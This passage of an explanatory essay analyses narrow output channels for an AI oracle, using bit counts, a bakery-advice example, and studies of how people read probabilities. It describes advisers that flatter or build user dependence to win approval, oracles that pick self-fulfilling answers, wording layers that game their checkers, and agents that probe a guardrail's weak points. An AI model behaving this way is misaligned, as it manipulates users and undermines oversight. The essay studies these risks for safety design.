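| A probability in whole percent | 101 | 6.7 |
| A probability to four decimal places | 10,001 | 13.3 |
| 100 probabilities in whole percent | 101¹⁰⁰ | about 670 |
| A reply of 300 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000³⁰⁰ | about 5,000 |

Each token in the last row adds log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits, so a hundred numerical answers can carry about as much information as 40 tokens of text. The figure of 5,000 bits is an upper limit, because nearly all 300-token strings are gibberish and a layer whose text has to make sense has far fewer to choose from.

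Processing a message cannot add information to it. If ordinary code turns 0.20 into a sentence, the sentence reveals no more about the oracle than the number did. A language model that has also read the user's message is a second source of information, so this limit doesn't apply to it.

### Room for influence and actual influence

The count measures only how much room there is for influence. A one-bit fire alarm that empties a building has more influence than five thousand bits of random letters. In the preference model example, picking one of eight drafts took only 3 bits but raised the share of users who received flattery from 20% to 83%.

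Small messages can also make a user dependent over time. An instruction to turn left or right carries just 1 bit, but Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, describes a driver who asks an assistant for directions, finds that it is usually right, and stops checking. A year later the driver follows every turn and could not find the way alone.

Oberman, a LawZero researcher, models this with a number ε, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes after each message:

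ε_next = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. Suppose an adviser earns approval in every round, and people approve more as they come to rely on it. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it lowers approval by 0.1 in the current round. It also raises ε from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval to every later round. The adviser values each round 5% less than the one before, and reliance does not fade during a session. With 14 rounds still to come, the later gains are worth 0.097, less than the 0.1 lost. With 15 to come, they are worth 0.102. The adviser's best strategy is therefore never to build reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but to do so in sessions of 16.

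Checking single messages would not reveal the difference. Oberman proves that no limit certified once at launch can bound the eventual loss of control if it ignores how long the relationship will last. An outside cap on ε, the degree to which the person defers to the adviser, does bound how much control the person can still lose, and wiping the memory often enough removes the adviser's incentive to build reliance. Neither undoes the effects of advice the person has already followed. A product can easily wipe its memory, but it is hard to see how it would cap a user's deference.

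The model describes an adviser that seeks approval. The Predictor's training is meant to rule out approval-seeking, but a wording layer's training may not. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who infers from a detour that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route.

### Choosing from a fixed list

The narrowest design is Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle, which picks its answer from a list that the designers have checked in advance. In the extreme case, it answers a single question with "yes" or "no". For broader questions, the designers could estimate how long a message must be to be dangerous and allow only shorter answers.

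Combining safe answers can produce a dangerous one. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They might have one oracle supply the first 5 bits and another the rest. If nobody can score the first half until the second arrives, each oracle could deliver half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions that people can break into parts and verifying each part before asking for the next.

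A short list of allowed answers leaves no room for compliments or slanted explanations, but an answer on the list can still make itself true. For example, an oracle that names the share most likely to rise this week may push up that share's price. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle scored on whether its answers come true could use free phrasing to find a self-fulfilling answer. A short list gives it fewer such answers to choose from. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking only questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle said nothing.

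A narrow channel means people can no longer ask whatever they like or talk at length to clarify terms, as Armstrong concedes in *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to such oracles. He gives the example of funders choosing among a million AI safety projects, which takes about 20 bits. The oracle names one team, the funders pick another at random and support both, and the oracle earns its reward if they judge a year later that the team it named did better.

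That reward would break consequence-invariance, because it depends on what happened after people acted on the answer. A developer with a Scientist AI could keep the list and drop the reward by having code query the Predictor about every project and print the name with the highest probability. For the bakery, a list of "yes" and "no" would be too coarse. The user would see "no" whether her chance of matching her salary was 0.20 or 0.45, and she might reasonably decide differently in those cases.

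### A number beside the exact statement

The next wider design shows a statement with a probability beside it, as in LawZero's example of rain in Montreal. For the bakery, the screen would show "The bakery pays the user at least her present salary in its third year" and "20%". This still leaves no room for encouragement after the number. If she meant to ask whether the bakery would survive, she can see that the product answered a different question.

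The design does nothing about the questions the translator left out. It also leaves a gap, because the statement is itself text. If a language model writes 20 tokens of it, they can carry about 330 bits, enough for "The bakery that her whole street is waiting for pays her at least her present salary". The channel is narrow only if the user writes or approves the statement, or if code assembles it from a form. The screen should also list the premises in the context x, so that she can see whether the answer assumes the landlord's low rent.

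Rounding to whole percentages also hides differences between small risks, since one in a thousand and one in a million both appear as 0%. A product that reports rare dangers could use a short list of steps such as "1 in 1,000" and "1 in 10,000", which would add only a few possible messages. The user still gets no reasons, and she has to work out for herself what 20% means for her decision.

### Templates filled by code

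A template puts the AI's probability into a fixed sentence, such as "There is a 20% chance that the bakery pays your present salary in its third year, and an 80% chance that it does not." If probabilities are rounded to whole percentages, a template can produce only 101 sentences for each statement, and an auditor could read them all in an afternoon. Two users with the same statement and the same probability get the same sentence.

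A slanted template would slant every reply, but the slant would be easy to see and one edit would remove it. The danger grows when code chooses among templates. Choosing among four templates adds only 2 bits, but if the choice depends on the user's profile, that is enough to send a warm version to hopeful users and a stern one to doubtful users.

Users will find templates stiff, and a template cannot answer a follow-up question that its writers did not foresee. To make the replies less stiff, developers could have a language model draft a hundred of them for common situations before launch. Staff would edit the drafts, and code would pick one by fixed rules. Each reply would read like ordinary prose, but choosing one of the hundred when the system is in use would convey at most 6.6 bits.

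### How people read numbers and words

A template can print a percentage, a word such as "unlikely", or both. *Words or Numbers?* (Bodenberger and Thommes, 2025) compared the two with 200 participants in the UK. Every participant drew five lottery tickets with different chances of winning 200 pence and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of the participants, 51 saw the chance as a percentage, and the other 149 saw it as a phrase from the reports of the UN's climate panel. Those 149 then wrote down what percentage they took each phrase to mean.

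| Phrase | Intended | Average reading | Lowest and highest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 1% | 10% | 0% and 95% |
| Unlikely | 25% | 27% | 0% and 80% |
| About as likely as not | 50% | 47% | 2% and 100% |
| Likely | 75% | 69% | 25% and 100% |
| Virtually certain | 99% | 92% | 20% and 100% |

The average readings of the three middle phrases are close to what the writers intended, but individual readings vary widely. Words also lowered the value people put on a ticket. When Bodenberger and Thommes kept only the participants who had read the phrase roughly as intended, those who saw words still asked about 14 pence less at 50% and 23 pence less at 75%. The difference was not statistically significant at the other three levels, including 25%, the level nearest to the bakery's 20%. Bodenberger and Thommes suggest that people dislike the vagueness itself.

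Showing people probabilities as numbers did not make them rational. Participants who saw that a ticket had a "1%" chance of winning asked for 75 pence for it, although it was worth 2 pence on average. A user could likewise understand "20%" and still give it far too much weight.

The probability people read into a word also depends on the subject. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* describes older experiments in which people took the same expression to mean a higher probability when the event was more common and, with frequency held constant, when the consequences were more severe. Readers could therefore take "unlikely" to mean different chances for rain and for bankruptcy, even if a table in the code had assigned it to 20% for both. Petridis and colleagues cite research in which a language model's interpretation of such words shifted towards its existing beliefs about the statement, much more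 than people's did. Because these readings vary, a template should print the number, followed by at most a word.

Even a percentage can be ambiguous when placed under a paragraph. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed eight chatbot users some replies labelled with figures such as "85%" and asked what the figures meant. Some took the figure as the chance that the reply was correct, others as the share of it that was accurate, and others as the share that came from the cited source. One assumed high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked. Several changed their minds during the interview. Putting the number beside one true-or-false statement should remove much of this confusion, although the study did not include that format.

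### Whether showing uncertainty changes decisions

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 adults in the United States. Each saw one chatbot reply, either right or wrong, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The reply came with a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), sources, sources with a sentence about how much the sources agreed, or no indicator. The indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the reply was correct. People were sceptical of the medical replies whichever indicator they saw.

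Other experiments have found that such displays change how people feel more than how well they decide. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low (about 5.9 versus 5.5 to 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7). The kind of explanation made no difference. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, yet their confidence rose. They would have done much better by copying the AI, which they had learned was right about 76% of the time.

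Showing uncertainty in finer detail did not reliably help either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty token by token made people agree with the AI more without making them better at spotting its errors. A display organised around the relations within an answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, perhaps because they relied on the display instead of checking.

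General warnings may also lower trust without helping people judge when to rely on a model. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), information about risks lowered people's trust in language models for health questions. Their confidence in deciding when to rely on one did not change significantly (3.85 out of 5 with the information, 3.97 without), though confidence ratings do not show whether people chose better.

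*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a possible reason why confidence scores often fail to improve decisions. In one experiment it reviews, people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but they also struggled with the low-confidence cases themselves, so they had no better answer to substitute. In another experiment, people's own observation of an AI's accuracy affected them more than its stated confidence. An oracle product could therefore print its record next to each answer, for example "Of 1,000 statements that we rated near 20%, 203 came true."

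Most of these experiments tested an AI's confidence in some other answer, whereas the oracle's number is the answer. A user with no estimate of her own may therefore give it more weight than these participants gave to a label. Even so, the evidence suggests that a narrow channel won't ensure people use the number well, though it can stop a product from slanting it.

### Letting a language model write the reply

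The next design up is a wording layer that never sees the user's opinions. Its reply may carry hundreds or thousands of bits, but almost none of them can depend on what she hopes to hear. The reply can still contain general praise and one-sided facts, and it can't respond to her worries.

The widest design lets the model see everything and then checks its text against the released numbers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* includes a tool that a developer could adapt, in which a language model splits a reply into assertions and judges how decisively the reply states each one. Given the oracle's 0.20, a checker would reject "You'll probably match your salary". It would accept "There's a 20% chance, and it takes courage to go after it", because the part about courage contradicts no number.

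Such a check narrows the channel only slightly. Suppose a layer that must write sensible English still has 1,000 bits of choice. A strict checker that accepted only one sensible reply in a million would remove log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits and leave 980. Shortening the reply does far more, since a limit of 30 tokens cuts the ceiling from about 5,000 bits to about 500. The checker is still worth having, because the replies it rejects include the plain falsehoods, and the product keeps most of the appeal of an ordinary chatbot. But the checker would probably be another language model with errors of its own, and a layer that rewrites its reply until it passes will tend to find replies that the checker wrongly accepts.

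### Limiting the questions

An interface can also restrict what users ask. Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that a public version of the Scientist AI may need only two limits. Users could query it only in factual syntax, and they could not ask how agents would behave. For example, they could not ask what an expert chemist would do in their position to synthesise LSD. A second copy of the Scientist AI would filter out such queries, along with any whose answers would likely cause serious harm.

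The bakery user could run into the second limit without any bad intentions. Suppose she types, "What would a kind adviser say to me?" The translator might turn this into "A kind adviser would tell her that the plan is exciting", and the oracle might return 0.85. That would be an accurate forecast of how kind advisers talk. The screen would show only a statement and a number, but she would still have received a compliment on a plan that has a 0.20 chance of matching her salary. Factual syntax alone does not prevent this, because what an adviser would say is also a fact about the world. The ban on questions about agents does prevent it, and also blocks the construction that writes a reply word by word, since each step is a question about how somebody's message would continue.

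But taken literally, the ban would also block most of what she needs to know. "The landlord will keep the rent low" is about what an agent will do, and whether the bakery survives depends on what its customers do. The designers might therefore allow questions about how things will turn out and ban questions about what someone would say or advise. People would soon find borderline statements, such as "The bank's letter about the plan will contain the word 'promising'". A filter that looked only for serious harm would let through both that statement and the kind adviser.

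The ban cannot apply to the whole system, because a guardrail has to query the AI about whether somebody will be poisoned, and a check for misleading text has to query it about what the reader will believe. It makes sense to apply the ban to users and to every language model in the outer layers, and to exempt only the audited code that runs the safety checks.

The first limit makes more sense for the statement y than for the context x. If everything in the context had to be a plain factual assertion, the translator could no longer record that the user *said* her rent would stay low. It would have to leave her claim out or enter it as a fact, which raises the answer from 0.20 to 0.35.

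### What an abstention reveals

Letting an interface show "noprediction" adds one possible message, which barely changes the bit count. That message can still be the most informative one, because under the rule that Bengio and colleagues define, whether the scaffold abstains depends on the number it would have released.

Suppose a poisoner submits 20 recipes for a toxin. For 18 of them, the oracle outputs a probability of success of about 0.01, and the scaffold releases it because it would only discourage him. For the other two, the probability is 0.55 and the scaffold abstains, so he can tell which two to try.

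The release rule could then even let the scaffold print the 0.55, because the number would add little to the harm that abstaining already causes. The case is similar to that of the bank's depositors, who might read silence as a warning.

One remedy is for the scaffold to use only the query when deciding whether to release an answer. It would abstain on a recipe if any number it might release could add too much risk, so all 20 recipes would get the same response and the poisoner would learn nothing about which ones work. But it would also withhold many harmless answers, such as a low probability that would have reassured a parent about two cleaning products.

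### When users take the number elsewhere

The most serious practical objection to narrow interfaces is that a user can copy "20%" into an ordinary chatbot and ask what it means for her. The chatbot will have her hopes, her history and the number as input, and may well reply that she has a real one-in-five chance and should be proud of herself. The narrow interface would then have moved the wording layer to another company, where the oracle's developers cannot audit it. Products also compete on how pleasant they are to talk to, so a company that offers only numbers and templates could lose its customers to one that adds friendly prose to the same oracle's output.

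For personal advice this objection is largely right. The user can at least compare what the chatbot says with the original number, which she saw first. Some people also want plain figures. Bodenberger and Thommes cite several studies in which people preferred to give probabilities in words but receive them as numbers, and most of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels. But in their survey of 1,000 American users of AI, asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer. It would be unwise to expect many people to choose a number over a conversation.

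Some uses need no conversation. When the oracle serves as a guardrail for an agent, code compares its probabilities with a threshold and sends the agent only "allowed" or "blocked". At 10,000 actions a day, this comes to 10,000 bits, about as many as two replies of 300 tokens, but no person reads them, so the oracle has no one to flatter. The agent may still learn from the decisions. Fifty attempts at the same action could reveal up to 50 bits about where the guardrail is weak, and a written explanation with each refusal would reveal far more.

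Forecasting tools are another such use. An insurer's software might request the probability of a flood at each of 50,000 addresses and put the results straight into a pricing formula, where accompanying text would get in the way. The insurer can compare suppliers by the Brier scores of their past forecasts, so a supplier gains nothing by writing more warmly.
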